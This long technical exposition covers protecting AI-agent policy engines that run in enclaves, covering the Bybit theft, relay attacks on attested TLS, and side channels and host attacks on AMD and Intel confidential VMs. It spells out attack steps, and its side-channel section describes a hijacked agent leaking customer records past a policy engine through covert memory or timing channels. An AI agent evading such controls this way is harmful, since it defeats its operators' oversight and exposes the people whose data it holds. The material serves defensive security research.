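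The wallet must also require the engine's signature. If any three of seven signers were enough and the engine was one of the seven, three deceived people could still have approved the theft without it. Rivas and colleagues suggest that an internal service checking transactions against set policies might have prevented the attack. To do so, the service would have had to withhold a signature that the wallet required. The attackers collected the signatures and submitted the transaction to Ethereum themselves, so they would have bypassed any check by Bybit between signing and submission.

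Rivas and colleagues also suggest a simpler remedy, a wallet that can send ether and tokens but has no general delegate call. This design would have removed this route to the money whether or not anyone was paying attention. It seems the better choice for a wallet that mostly makes one kind of transfer, though Bybit would have given up some flexibility.

### Facts that come from outside the enclave

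The engine can read the destination and amount from the transaction itself, but many rules depend on facts that are not in it. ZeroCopy's example of a maximum value is 10,000 dollars per transaction. To apply that to ether, someone has to supply the price. If $a$ is the amount of ether, $p$ the price and $c$ the cap, the engine checks

$$a \times p \le c$$

If the host reports a tenth of the true price, an agent can send 100,000 dollars under a 10,000-dollar cap. The time and the suppliers' account details also come from outside the enclave, as in the supplier example.

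Even the effect of a transaction can depend on outside facts. Trail of Bits notes that the same function can have different results in different token contracts, and the program behind Bybit's wallet changed while its address stayed the same. An engine could simulate the transaction first, but it would need an accurate copy of the blockchain's current state.

If a price service signs each price, the host can't alter it on the way to the enclave, but the engine must still trust the service to report the right price. The host can also withhold the latest price and supply an older one with a genuine signature. The enclave can use a timestamp to detect the old price only if it has a reliable clock. Taking the median of several services protects against a few wrong prices, provided the services don't all copy from the same source. Bybit's three approvals had this weakness because they all relied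 on the same source.

Consent is harder to establish than a price, because a signature proves that somebody used a key but not that they understood what they were signing. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) explains that a hardware wallet needs its own display because malware on a computer could make a software wallet show the correct details while the user approved something else. An enclave in a data centre has no screen, so it needs a trusted device at the user's end. Omega also needs one when it asks for the user's permission.

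A trusted display also needs text that people can understand. EIP-7730, a newer standard, lets an application's developers specify how a device describes each function. Instead of raw numbers, the user might read "Swap 0.5 ETH for minimum 800 USDC". The developers submit the specification to a registry, and Ledger's security team reviews it. The registry and its reviewers then become part of the supply chain, so Trail of Bits overstates the protection when it says that no compromised supply chain could alter a transaction without altering its description. In the forum discussion *Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions*, one participant objected that a contract could come with a reassuring description and do something else. Another noted that users would still have to recognise addresses, and an attacker can choose one that looks familiar.

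Software is better than people at comparing addresses. At Bybit, a policy engine could have automatically approved ordinary transfers to known wallets and held everything else for a person to examine on a trusted display. People would then have seen far fewer requests and had an obvious reason to look closely at each one.

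## Attested connections that end at the wrong machine

When a policy engine runs on a remote server, the user has to know that the machine receiving a request is the one whose attestation report they verified. In 2026, researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showed that the usual safeguard, which is to include a hash of the enclave's public key in the report, can fail, as can six other methods. A client can verify a genuine report from a genuine enclave and still encrypt its data for an attacker's machine.

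### A handshake that carries a report

TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic, begins with a handshake. The client picks a secret number $x$ and the server a secret number $y$. They send each other $g^x$ and $g^y$, and each uses its own secret number to compute the shared secret $g^{xy}$, which an eavesdropper can't compute. The server also sends a certificate containing a public key, and signs the exchange with the matching private key. An ordinary certificate ties the server to a name, such as a web address, but gives no information about the server's software.

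Attested TLS adds that information. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, describe how their company's product, Cocos AI, did it until early 2026. The client sends a random number $n$ with its opening message. The enclave generates a new key pair for this connection and requests an attestation report containing

$$d = \text{SHA3-512}(\text{public key},\ n)$$

It then puts the report in its certificate. The client checks the report's signature and measurement, recomputes $d$, and continues the handshake only if everything matches. If the certificate is self-signed, the report is the client's only evidence of who is at the other end.

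In pre-handshake attestation, the enclave produces its report before the two sides start setting up the connection. In intra-handshake attestation, it sends the report during setup, and in post-handshake attestation, it sends the report over the finished connection.

### Diversion and relay

Sardar's group found two different attacks, and news coverage in July 2026 conflated them. For example, SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) presents the failed tests of relay attacks as part of a report on diversion.

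In a diversion attack, the client's connection goes to a different enclave that runs the same software. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) studies protocols in which the attestation report replaces the ordinary certificate, so the client learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is. Anyone who controls the network can redirect the client to any such enclave in the world. This does little harm if every enclave is sound, but an attacker who has broken into one machine can send other people's connections there.

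In a relay attack, the report comes from a sound enclave and the data goes somewhere else. Against a design like the old Cocos AI one, it runs as follows:

1. The client sends its opening message, with $n$ and $g^x$, towards the genuine enclave. The attacker intercepts it.
2. The attacker contacts the genuine enclave, posing as a client, and passes on $n$.
3. The enclave generates its key pair and returns a certificate with a valid report on that key and $n$.
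4. The attacker gets hold of the enclave's private key for this connection.
5. The attacker picks a secret number $z$, sends $g^z$ and the enclave's certificate to the client, and signs the exchange with the stolen key.
6. The client finds the right measurement, the right $n$, the right public key and a valid signature. It encrypts its data using $g^{xz}$, which the attacker can also compute.

The fourth step is the hard one, and some designs don't require it. If the report contains only $n$, the attacker can use his own key pair.

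### Seven ways to bind a report, and why none worked

In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) analysed the relay with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. They modelled TLS 1.3 with the server as the attester, and left out client authentication and connections that start from a key shared in advance. In their model, the attacker can forward, alter and inject messages, and may also learn the enclave's private TLS key. The attacker doesn't have the attestation key, so they can't forge a report.

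The property they tested says that the client and the enclave must agree on the connection's secret whenever they agree on the report. If the client accepts report $e$ on a connection with secret $s$, and the enclave issued $e$ on a connection with secret $t$, then

$$\text{Client}(e, s) \land \text{Server}(e, t) \Rightarrow s = t$$

They defined three levels of this property, based on which secret must match: the shared secret $g^{xy}$, the key that encrypts the client's handshake messages, or the key that encrypts the client's application data. Each level implies the ones before it. In the relay above, the client's secret is $g^{xz}$ and the enclave's is different, so the design fails even the first level.

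In *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, Sardar (2026) told the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, that all seven designs failed at that level. The affected products included Edgeless Systems' Contrast, which runs applications in confidential virtual machines, and Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features on WhatsApp messages inside enclaves.

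| What the report contains | Used by | How the relay gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| The random number TLS already sends | Meta's earlier design | The attacker forwards the number |
| A separate random number for attestation | | The attacker forwards the number |
| An "early exporter", a value computed from the client's opening message | | The attacker forwards the message |
| The server's public key | | The attacker uses the leaked private key |
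| Attestation number and early exporter | | The attacker forwards both |
| Attestation number and public key | Contrast, Cocos AI, Meta's updated design | The attacker forwards the number and uses the leaked key |
| Attestation number, public key and early exporter | An early IETF draft | The attacker forwards the message and uses the leaked key |

None of these values depends on the secret that the client shares with the other side. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet therefore propose a value that does depend on it, and add it to the message in which the server signs the handshake. An attacker with the private key can still sign, but the enclave's report then covers the enclave's own connection and won't match the client's. To pass the check, the attacker would also need the enclave's secret number $y$.

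This reaches the second level. According to the researchers, no report sent during the handshake can reach the third level by itself. The key for application data depends on every handshake message through the server's last one, and the report has to be sent before that message.

### How much depends on the stolen key

Miladinovic and colleagues accept the analysis but point to the fourth step: "If the private key never leaves the TEE, our protocol is secure." An attacker who can read that key from the enclave's memory may well be able to read the user's data there too, and would then have little need for a relay. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for proving which organisation a machine belongs to, even classes designs that bind the server's certificate as robust, because it assumes the key leaks only through a physical attack.

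*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists ways for the private key to get out even while the enclave's memory stays protected. Someone may supply the key from outside when the enclave starts, or copy a virtual machine together with the state of its random number generator. The generator may also be faulty. Some AMD Zen 5 processors, for example, could return insufficiently random values while reporting success. In each case the report would still be valid, because the processor signs whatever value the software supplies and doesn't check how the software got the key.

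A leaked key is also more useful to an attacker the longer the enclave keeps it. Cocos AI generated a new key for every connection, so an attacker would have had to obtain it before the client timed out. If an enclave keeps the same key for a month, an attacker who obtains it once can relay connections for up to a month.

Published severity scores are a poor guide to how serious these relay attacks are. The flaw, catalogued as CVE-2026-33697, has a score of 7.5 out of 10. Sardar and colleagues compare that with lower scores for several attacks on enclave hardware and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. But according to the US government's record, NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an attacker must first extract the private key through physical access, a side channel or a similar hardware attack, so it makes little sense to rank the relay above the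 kind of attack that makes it possible. The researchers' tally of 14 published advisories is also inflated, because three entries are the same Cocos AI flaw in different databases and another concerns Contrast policies that fail to detect some substituted software images.

The weakness in the protocols is nevertheless well established. The paper passed peer review for the ESORICS 2026 conference, and Sardar and colleagues report that several IETF participants reproduced the results. The researchers have kept their attack code private and say they took no data from any real system.

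### Private Processing, Contrast and the vendors' fixes

SC Media linked CVE-2026-33697 to Meta and Contrast, but NVD's record lists only Cocos AI, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2. The other two products had the same kind of weakness, and their developers have responded differently.

Meta had already dealt with a related problem. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that, before the review, Private Processing's reports contained neither a timestamp nor a random value from the client. An attacker who broke into an enclave once could have saved its report and TLS keys and replayed them indefinitely. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists this as one of eight high-severity findings. The reviewers missed the relay attack, and Sardar notes that they used no formal methods.

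According to Sardar, by March 2026 Meta's reports contained the random number that the client sends in TLS. He objected that this still didn't prove freshness because the number wasn't chosen for attestation, although it is hard to see how an old report could contain a number the client had just drawn. The relay was the more serious problem, since an attacker could forward that number without stealing any key. Meta's updated specification uses a separate attestation number and the server's public key, so a relay now needs the private key. Sardar and colleagues said in September that both Meta's system and Contrast "remained vulnerable" to an attacker who has that key.

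Two of Meta's other safeguards offer limited protection against a relay attack. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a check of each enclave's measurement against a log kept by another company. That check succeeds in a relay attack because the report comes from approved software. Meta also routes requests through an outside relay service that hides the user's address, which should prevent an attacker from steering a chosen user to a chosen machine. It would not stop an attacker willing to read the messages of whoever connects.

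Edgeless Systems published an advisory on 29 July 2026 acknowledging that Contrast's attestation was vulnerable to relays. Privasys, another vendor, archived its intra-handshake code in September and moved to post-handshake attestation. Cocos AI had no patch when the CVE appeared in March, but its *Beyond the Identity Crisis* says version 0.9.0 fixes the flaw by separating the exchange of evidence from the encrypted channel and binding the two together. Even a sound protocol doesn't help if the client fails to check the field that should hold the binding. In August the company published two more critical advisories, one of them for accepting AMD reports in which that field was empty or missing.

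### The unfinished standard

The IETF set up a working group called SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport) to standardise attested connections. *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) says it is the first IETF group whose charter calls for formal analysis. The group had not finished a standard by September 2026. One intra-handshake draft was withdrawn in July, and its successor adds a second, post-handshake attestation for long connections. Sardar and colleagues argue that if the second attestation prevents relays, the first adds needless complexity.

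The main alternative attests only after the handshake is complete. Both sides can then derive a value from the connection, and the enclave includes that value in its report. As of April, Sardar knew of no attacks on this design. He is also a co-author of the draft describing it, so his case against the rival design deserves scrutiny, which others in the group are giving it.

With post-handshake attestation, the connection can carry data before the client has verified anything, so the client has to wait. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a way to enforce that wait without changing TLS. A gate on the client's side holds back everything after the opening message while the server proves that its half of the key exchange, $g^y$, came from inside the protected machine. If the proof fails, the gate discards the waiting data.

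### A strict engine somewhere else

Suppose the company that pays its suppliers through an agent sends each payment request to a remote policy engine, and verifies a report showing that the engine enforces the 10,000-dollar limit. In a relay attack, the report accurately describes the real engine, but the request goes to the attacker's machine instead. That machine reads the invoice and any password sent with it, and can answer "permitted" to a payment the real engine would have refused.

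If the bank or payment tool acts on any answer that arrives over the connection, the attacker can approve the payment. Requiring a fresh report that covers the policy, the request and the verdict prevents this, because the genuine engine would report a refusal and the attacker can't produce a report of approval. The attacker has still read the request, however. If the attacker diverts the connection to a machine whose attestation key has leaked, they could forge the approval report too.

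Some deployments avoid much of the problem by withholding secrets the impostor needs. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) recommends "attest-then-provision", in which an enclave receives its secrets only after it passes attestation. Van Lare's employer, Anjuna, sells a system built this way. For the supplier payments, a key service could hold the bank credential and release it only to an attested engine. An impostor could then collect requests but couldn't pay anyone.

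This works under several assumptions:

- The service encrypts the credential to a key that the enclave generated and named in its report. If it sends the credential over a connection open to relays, the attacker receives it. Sardar's own example of what a client might lose is a decryption key.
- That key stays inside the enclave. Key release rests on the same assumption as a report bound to a public key, but the enclave can at least use a different key from the one that signs its TLS connections.
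- The service releases credentials only to machines it knows. Otherwise someone with a broken enclave elsewhere can run the approved software there and ask for the credential.
- The bank accepts payments only with that credential.

An IETF draft on attestation security attributes diversion to reports that lack a unique hardware identifier. A client that checks for one needs a trustworthy list of the right identifiers. A company that owns its servers can compile such a list, but a WhatsApp user can't and would have to accept one from Meta. The list wouldn't stop a relay, because the relayed report comes from a machine that is on it.

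When an agent and its policy engine run in the same confidential virtual machine, as in Omega, their messages don't cross a network where an attacker could intercept them. The user still has to send the task from outside, and if the task contains confidential details, the connection carrying it must end inside that machine.

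## Side channels: what an enclave leaks while it works

Once a confidential task has reached the right machine, the processor keeps the hypervisor from reading it. But the hypervisor still schedules the virtual machine, gives it memory and runs on the same chip, so it can observe its behavior. On real AMD and Intel servers, researchers have used such observations to work out which website a user reported and to recover prompts sent to a language model.

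### What the hypervisor can still observe

Programs use different memory and run different instructions depending on their data. A hypervisor has four main ways to detect this:

- **Page faults.** The hypervisor can mark a page (4,096 bytes of memory) as unavailable. When the enclave next needs that page, the processor pauses it and notifies the hypervisor, which notes the page and makes it available again. Repeating this produces an ordered list of the pages the program used.
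- **Caches.** A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data in lines of 64 bytes. The enclave and the hypervisor share caches, so the hypervisor can time its own memory accesses to find out which lines the enclave has just used.
- **Performance counters.** Processors count events such as branches taken, to help programmers speed up their software. These counts can reveal which way a program's decisions went.
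- **Interrupts.** A precisely timed interrupt can stop the enclave after a single instruction. This is called single-stepping, and it lets the hypervisor take the other measurements after every instruction.

Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2025) note in *SNPeek* that Intel, AMD and Arm all exclude page-level and cache leakage from their threat models for confidential virtual machines. That leaves each application's developers to deal with it.

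### A refusal that takes less time

Suppose a policy engine has a secret limit $L$ on each payment and a list $R$ of approved recipients. It checks the amount first, which takes 1 microsecond, and refuses at once if the amount is too high. Otherwise it searches the list, which takes another 20 microseconds, and refuses if the recipient isn't there. Signing an approval takes 80 more. For a payment of $a$ to recipient $r$, the total time in microseconds is

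$$T = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a > L \\ 21 & \text{if } a \le L \text{ and } r \notin R \\ 101 & \text{if } a \le L \text{ and } r \in R \end{cases}$$

The host can't read the encrypted request or reply, but the duration tells it the decision and, for a refusal, the reason.

An attacker who controls the host and can also submit requests, perhaps through a hijacked agent, can find $L$. He requests payments to a recipient who isn't on the list. The engine refuses them all with the same message and no money moves, but a refusal after 21 microseconds means the amount was within the limit. If $L$ is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 16,384, each request can halve the remaining range, so 14 requests are enough ($2^{14} = 16{,}384$). Random variation in the timings only slows him down. Averaging 100 measurements at each step makes the error ten times smaller, so he might need 1,400 requests.

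The usual fix is to perform every check on every request and combine the results at the end. Padding all replies to the same duration would not be enough, because the code that signs approvals may be on its own memory page, and the hypervisor would detect when the engine used that page.

### When the same data gives the same ciphertext

Even an engine that always runs the same instructions and touches the same addresses can leak on AMD hardware. SEV-SNP encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes, and the result depends only on the virtual machine's key $k$, the physical address $a$ and the data $m$:

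$$c = E_k(a, m)$$

The encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Unless the hardware prevents the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext, the hypervisor can tell when a block changes and when it returns to an earlier value.

Suppose the engine stores its verdict at a fixed address, as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and the rest of the block stays the same. The hypervisor sees only two ciphertexts there. Once it has matched one of them to a payment, it can read every later verdict. Developers can avoid this by mixing a fresh random value into the block before each write, but they would have to do so wherever the program stores sensitive data.

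At the CCS conference in 2025, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde presented Heracles, a chosen-plaintext attack on SEV-SNP. In such an attack, the attacker gets chosen data encrypted under the victim's key and compares the result with the ciphertext they want to read. If the encryption is deterministic, a match at the same address confirms the guess. A completely unknown block has $2^{128}$ possible values, too many to guess, but an attacker who knows all but one byte needs at most 256 guesses. In *Proof of Cloud* (2025), Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues treat the attack as evidence that a malicious hypervisor can extract secrets from a confidential virtual machine's memory without physical access.

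AMD addresses this channel with Ciphertext Hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted memory. Asad and colleagues say it closes the channel on current processors and that a virtual machine can require it. Older processors remain exposed, and so do newer ones if the operator hasn't enabled the feature. According to Zhang and colleagues, KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, did not yet support it in 2025. Anyone deploying a policy engine on SEV-SNP should therefore require Ciphertext Hiding rather than assume it is on. The feature doesn't stop someone from reading ciphertext off the memory bus, and it has no effect on leaks through page faults or caches. Intel TDX already returns a fixed pattern when the hypervisor tries to read protected memory.

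### SNPeek: measuring leaks on AMD servers

Zhang and colleagues at CISPA and Google built SNPeek to measure how much real applications leak on SEV-SNP. They modified KVM to record page faults, cache use, performance counters and ciphertext changes, then trained statistical models to infer the protected data from the recordings.

Attestation makes this training easier. Users can check a measurement only if the software is public and reproducible, so an attacker can run an identical copy on his own machine with inputs he knows. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that the service's operator could add fake users.

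They scored each attack against guessing. If the attacker must choose between two equally likely answers and is right with probability $p$, the normalised advantage is

$$A = \frac{p - 0.5}{0.5}$$

so 0 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is always right. Where the choices were not equally likely, they compared the attack with always picking the likeliest answer.

| Application | What the attacker tried to learn | Advantage |
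|---|---|---|
| Private database, scanning every record | Which of two records the user looked up last | 0.03 from pages, 0.80 with ciphertext |
| Private database, Signal's ORAM | The same | 0.03 from pages, 0.32 with ciphertext |
| Counting popular websites | Which of two sites one user reported | 1.0 |
| Counting popular websites | Whether the user's site was one of 301 revealing ones | 1.0 |
| Counting popular websites | Which of the 301 it was | 0.44 |

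The database test began with Project Oak, Google's platform for enclave applications. Without extra protection, different lookups used visibly different pages and cache lines. Zhang and colleagues tried two defences: reading every record on each lookup, and oblivious RAM (ORAM), which moves data around so that the pattern of accesses doesn't depend on the record requested. Both hid the lookup well from an attacker who saw only page accesses. An attacker who also saw ciphertext guessed the lookup correctly about 90 per cent of the time against the full scan and 66 per cent against ORAM. The ORAM software comes from the messaging app Signal, which designed it for Intel SGX. SGX doesn't have this ciphertext leak, so the result doesn't show a flaw in Signal's own service.

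The website test used a simplified version of Google's code for finding common items in users' data, which its Gboard keyboard uses to discover new words. The attacker added 99 fake users who all reported site A. If the real user also reported A, the program had one site to process. Otherwise, it had two and ran a loop one more time. The attacker could tell the difference every time just by counting pages, so Ciphertext Hiding would not have helped.

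In the last test, the attacker supplied some of the code. Google's Privacy Sandbox was designed to let advertisers run their own functions on protected data, without direct access to a network or logs. Zhang and colleagues wrote a malicious function that read each secret byte and changed whichever of 256 memory blocks matched its value, while the hypervisor watched which block's ciphertext changed. This is a covert channel, a deliberate signal sent through something not meant for communication. It carried 497 kilobits a second without errors, enough to send a 256-bit key in half a millisecond or a megabyte of customer data in 16 seconds. A version that used page faults instead of ciphertext also worked, but Zhang and colleagues don't report its speed.

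The maintainers of all three Google projects acknowledged the problem and said they were working on better protection. The attacks slow the victim. Recording pages stretched one task from 0.46 milliseconds to 0.56 seconds, and single-stepping stretched it to 8.67 seconds. Zhang and colleagues left single-stepping out of their main tests because of this slowdown, and their attacks were nearly as effective without it.

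### Single-stepping on Intel TDX

Single-stepping matters most for short pieces of code such as those that handle keys. *SEV-Step* (2023) showed that a hypervisor could reliably single-step a SEV-SNP virtual machine, and used this in a cache attack on Linux disk encryption. *Obelix* (2025) reported that there was still no known proposal for a countermeasure on AMD.

Intel built a defense against single-stepping into TDX. When TDX's trusted firmware detected suspiciously short runs, it executed a random number of further instructions before returning control to the hypervisor. *TDXdown* defeated the detection in 2024 by lowering the processor's clock frequency, which made each run appear long enough. Intel then replaced the timing check with a count of the instructions executed. *TDXploit* (Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) reports that firmware version 1.5.06 stopped every single-stepping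 attack then known, and presents a new one that still works.

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to the random number generator behind the countermeasure, which shares its state among all the virtual machines on a processor core. An attacker can study the generator from his own virtual machine and choose a moment when the victim will advance by only one instruction. Each step takes about 3.7 milliseconds, so stepping through a million instructions would take about an hour, long enough for a simple time limit to expose the attack. Intel has announced plans to fix the flaw.

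Rauscher and colleagues also found a cache attack that can target any memory location in a TDX virtual machine, because the instruction for clearing a cache line bypasses Intel's defences. They used it to recover a full AES encryption key from 8,986 recorded encryptions. The AES code used lookup tables, which have long been known to leak and which OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disables by default. The result demonstrates the cache attack but doesn't show that well-written encryption code leaks. By combining the attack with single-stepping, they also recovered the secret behind one-time login codes from a single recording.

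### Recovering prompts from language-model inference

Hornetz and colleagues found further ways to observe TDX, none of which needs single-stepping. The hypervisor can't edit page tables directly under TDX, but it can block and unblock ranges of memory, which gives it the same list of pages. Reading a protected address returns no data, but the time the read takes shows whether the enclave has recently used that cache line.

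They used these signals to attack tokenization, the step in which a language model's software splits text into short pieces (tokens) and looks up a number for each. The program they tested, llama.cpp, stores the tokens in a hash map, so each lookup touches memory locations that depend on the text. An attacker who knows where each token is stored can work out the prompt from the locations used. Finding those locations took about six hours and thousands of the attacker's own prompts, but it only has to be done once, because the layout stays the same until the program restarts.

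After that, a single recording of each prompt was enough:

| | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the real prompt | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Prompts recovered perfectly, of 500 | 287 | 316 |
| Full credit card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |

The first two rows come from single-sentence questions, after GPT-5 nano cleaned up the recovered text. The other two come from the raw output on 500 made-up personal profiles. With monitoring on, tokenizing a question took 62 milliseconds for Llama and 346 for Gemma, which a user would hardly notice. A confidential GPU wouldn't prevent the attack, because tokenization normally runs on the CPU.

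Both models had only a billion parameters, but the attack depends on the vocabulary and the lookup code, not the model's size. A private vocabulary would block this version of the attack, though companies usually build on public models and keep their vocabularies. In November 2025, Hornetz and colleagues informed Intel and six companies that rely on confidential computing for private inference, including Apple, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

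This complicates one remedy for the Proof-of-Guardrail design, moving the guardrail model into the enclave so that the measurement covers it. The guardrail would then tokenize every message inside the enclave, and a hostile host might be able to read the messages in the same way.

### What a policy engine can lose

The most serious leak is the engine's signing key, since a thief who has it no longer needs the engine's approval. It is also the leak developers best know how to prevent, because cryptographers have spent decades writing code whose timing and memory use don't depend on the key. But that code has to be free of mistakes. *TDXdown* describes a complete attack on the encryption library wolfSSL that exploited small timing differences.

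Leaked rules or decisions do less damage. An attacker who learns a secret payment limit still can't exceed it, but he can keep his thefts just below it. The host might also learn whom a company pays if the engine looks up recipients in an ordinary hash map like the one in llama.cpp. If the company has published its rules so that outsiders can check them, only the requests and decisions need protection. Some decisions will be obvious anyway, because only an approved payment causes a message to the bank.

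A covert channel defeats the engine's purpose more directly. Suppose an agent is allowed to read customer records, but the engine refuses every attempt to send them out. If the agent is hijacked and can run its own code, it could signal the records to the host through its use of memory, as the malicious function did in SNPeek. The engine would log no forbidden request, because memory accesses don't pass through it. Complete mediation would have to cover everything the agent does that outsiders can observe, and no engine that checks tool calls can do that.

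This attack needs both a hostile host and a hijacked or malicious agent. Even with an honest host, such an agent could leak data through the timing of permitted requests, for example by waiting one second for a 0 and two seconds for a 1. A 16-digit card number takes about 54 bits to encode, so anyone watching the encrypted traffic could receive it in under two minutes.

### Defences and their costs

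Constant-time code, which runs the same instructions and touches the same addresses regardless of the secret, is the right choice for keys and short rule checks. With it, the toy engine would spend a negligible 101 microseconds on every request. Zhang and colleagues consider the approach impractical for large general-purpose programs, and the agent is such a program.

Data-oblivious lookup makes every search look alike. Hornetz and colleagues found that it took 53 to 369 times longer than an ordinary hash map for Llama 3.2's vocabulary, but each token still took only microseconds, far less than the model needs to answer a short prompt. A policy engine with a few hundred approved recipients could instead compare each request with all of them. However, SNPeek's results show that neither method is enough on AMD processors without Ciphertext Hiding.

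Noise is cheaper than making every run identical, but it protects only the signal that its designer considered. Zhang and colleagues added a random number of dummy entries to the website counter, about 200 on average at their strictest setting. They used differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what an observer sees. With parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, it bounds the normalised advantage:

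$$A \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}{2} + \delta$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a negligible $\delta$, an attacker choosing between two sites should be right at most 52.6 per cent of the time. This bound held when the attacker used the number of times the loop ran. But an earlier stage of the program also leaked information through how often it used each page, and the attacker exceeded the bound by using that leak.

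Operators can also switch off hyperthreading, which lets two programs run on one processor core at the same time. This reduces throughput somewhat, but it prevents an attacker from watching the cache from the enclave's own core while the enclave is running. It wouldn't stop TDXRay, which can examine the cache from a different core, or from the same core after pausing the enclave.

Another option is to detect the attack. Hornetz and colleagues suggest that a monitor inside the virtual machine could watch for unusual numbers of page faults and cache misses. They haven't tested this, and the monitor would have to distinguish an attack from a busy host's ordinary memory management.

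Only the manufacturers can remove many of these signals at the source. They consider side channels mostly the customer's responsibility, but they have fixed some of them. Google's review of TDX 1.5 describes Intel's single-stepping countermeasures as defence in depth, meaning an extra layer outside the formal guarantee. AMD is restricting access to performance counters starting with its Zen 5 processors, which would also make it harder for an attacker to confirm that he has advanced by exactly one instruction. Hornetz and colleagues propose that Intel change the cache so that the hypervisor's reads no longer disturb the enclave's cache lines, and let customers disable the blocking of memory pages. Until such changes arrive, the host can still watch pages and caches even when the attestation report shows every setting is correct.

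A time limit is a weak defence against covert channels. At SNPeek's rate, a function that runs for 10 milliseconds can send about 620 bytes, enough for several keys. Controlling what the agent can read is a better defence. A proxy like OBPE removes protected fields before a reply reaches the agent, so the agent can't leak them through any covert channel. The agent also can't leak a credential that only the engine holds.

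## Fabricked and other software attacks on the enclave platform

A host that can only watch an enclave may learn a policy engine's payment limit, but one that can write to the engine's memory can raise the limit. In 2026, researchers published several software-only attacks that give a hostile host this sort of control over AMD and Intel enclaves. The manufacturers have patched most of the flaws, and users can check for the patches through attestation. On one generation of AMD servers, however, an attacker can forge the evidence that the patches are installed.

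### How Fabricked empties the memory table

SEV-SNP uses a reverse map table to record which virtual machine owns each page. The table sits in ordinary memory, so some of its entries have to protect the pages that hold it. AMD's secure processor, the small separate processor that also signs attestation reports, writes those entries when the server switches SEV-SNP on. Until then, the hypervisor can write to that memory freely.

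*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) shows how to make the secure processor's first writes disappear. An AMD server processor consists of several chips joined by a network called Infinity Fabric, whose routing rules determine which addresses lead to memory and which to devices such as network cards. The secure processor sets and locks the memory rules. The motherboard's start-up firmware sets the device rules, and AMD treats this firmware as untrusted because a cloud provider can replace it.

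When the firmware has finished, it should ask the secure processor to lock the device rules too. The secure processor never verified that the lock was on, so malicious firmware could leave the rules unlocked for the hypervisor to change later. Device rules also affect the secure processor's writes to memory, because the network applies those rules first. If the hypervisor adds a false device rule that covers the table's addresses, the writes are sent to a device that doesn't exist, and the network discards them. The secure processor then reports that SEV-SNP is ready, while the table still contains whatever the hypervisor put there.

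### Debug mode and forged reports

Once the hypervisor controls the table, it can write to pages that only the secure processor should change. One of these pages holds the virtual machine's debug setting. In debug mode, the hypervisor can have the secure processor decrypt the machine's memory or write to it. A verifier would reject a machine that started in this mode, so Schlüter and colleagues switched debug mode on after attestation.

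The page is encrypted, and the hypervisor can't choose what it will decrypt to. But changing the ciphertext scrambles the 16 bytes around the setting, and the debug bit then has an even chance of coming out as 1. If it doesn't, the hypervisor tries again. The expected number of tries is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k \cdot 2^{-k} = 2$$

and in 1,006 experiments the average was 1.97. The attack took 1.59 milliseconds on average, and the virtual machine can't detect the failed tries.

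Schlüter and colleagues also forged attestation reports without stealing the attestation key. The secure processor keeps the software's measurement on the same page and copies it into each report. The researchers ran altered software, replaced its measurement with one saved from the unaltered version, and got a report that matched the unaltered version every time.

An administrator who uses this attack can once again edit a policy engine's rules, skip its check or copy its signing key. He could also run an engine that approves everything and present the strict engine's measurement. Omega's internal separation wouldn't stop him, because SEV-SNP stores the permissions for its privilege levels in the same table.

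### How far the Fabricked patch goes

The researchers tested only one processor, an EPYC 9135 from AMD's newest generation, Zen 5. They had no suitable motherboard for older generations and didn't want to risk damaging a rented cloud machine. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes the flaw as affecting "some Zen 5-based products" but lists firmware updates for the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series, which go back to Zen 3. Owners of older chips should therefore assume they need the update. AMD released the server updates between 26 November and 15 December 2025 and published the advisory on 14 April 2026.

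Schlüter and colleagues say the secure processor should check the lock and then rebuild its own map of memory, because malicious firmware could otherwise set a false rule before locking. AMD's advisory mentions only the missing lock check. The researchers couldn't tell whether correcting the order of the routing rules would require new hardware.

More flaws of this kind seem likely. The 2025 attack RMPocalypse corrupted the same table through a different gap in its initialisation. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) misroutes the secure processor's memory accesses by changing the addresses of internal devices. In a May bulletin, AMD (2026) disclosed another missing lock, which could let an attacker run code on the secure processor. Intel also has to check routing rules set by untrusted firmware, but it doesn't document how, so Schlüter and colleagues couldn't test for an equivalent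 attack there.

### StackWarp: turning a refusal into a permission

When a program calls a function, the processor saves the return address on the stack, an area of memory that also holds the function's local variables. A register called the stack pointer marks the current position in the stack. If the pointer is off by a few bytes, the program may return to the wrong place or read the wrong variable.

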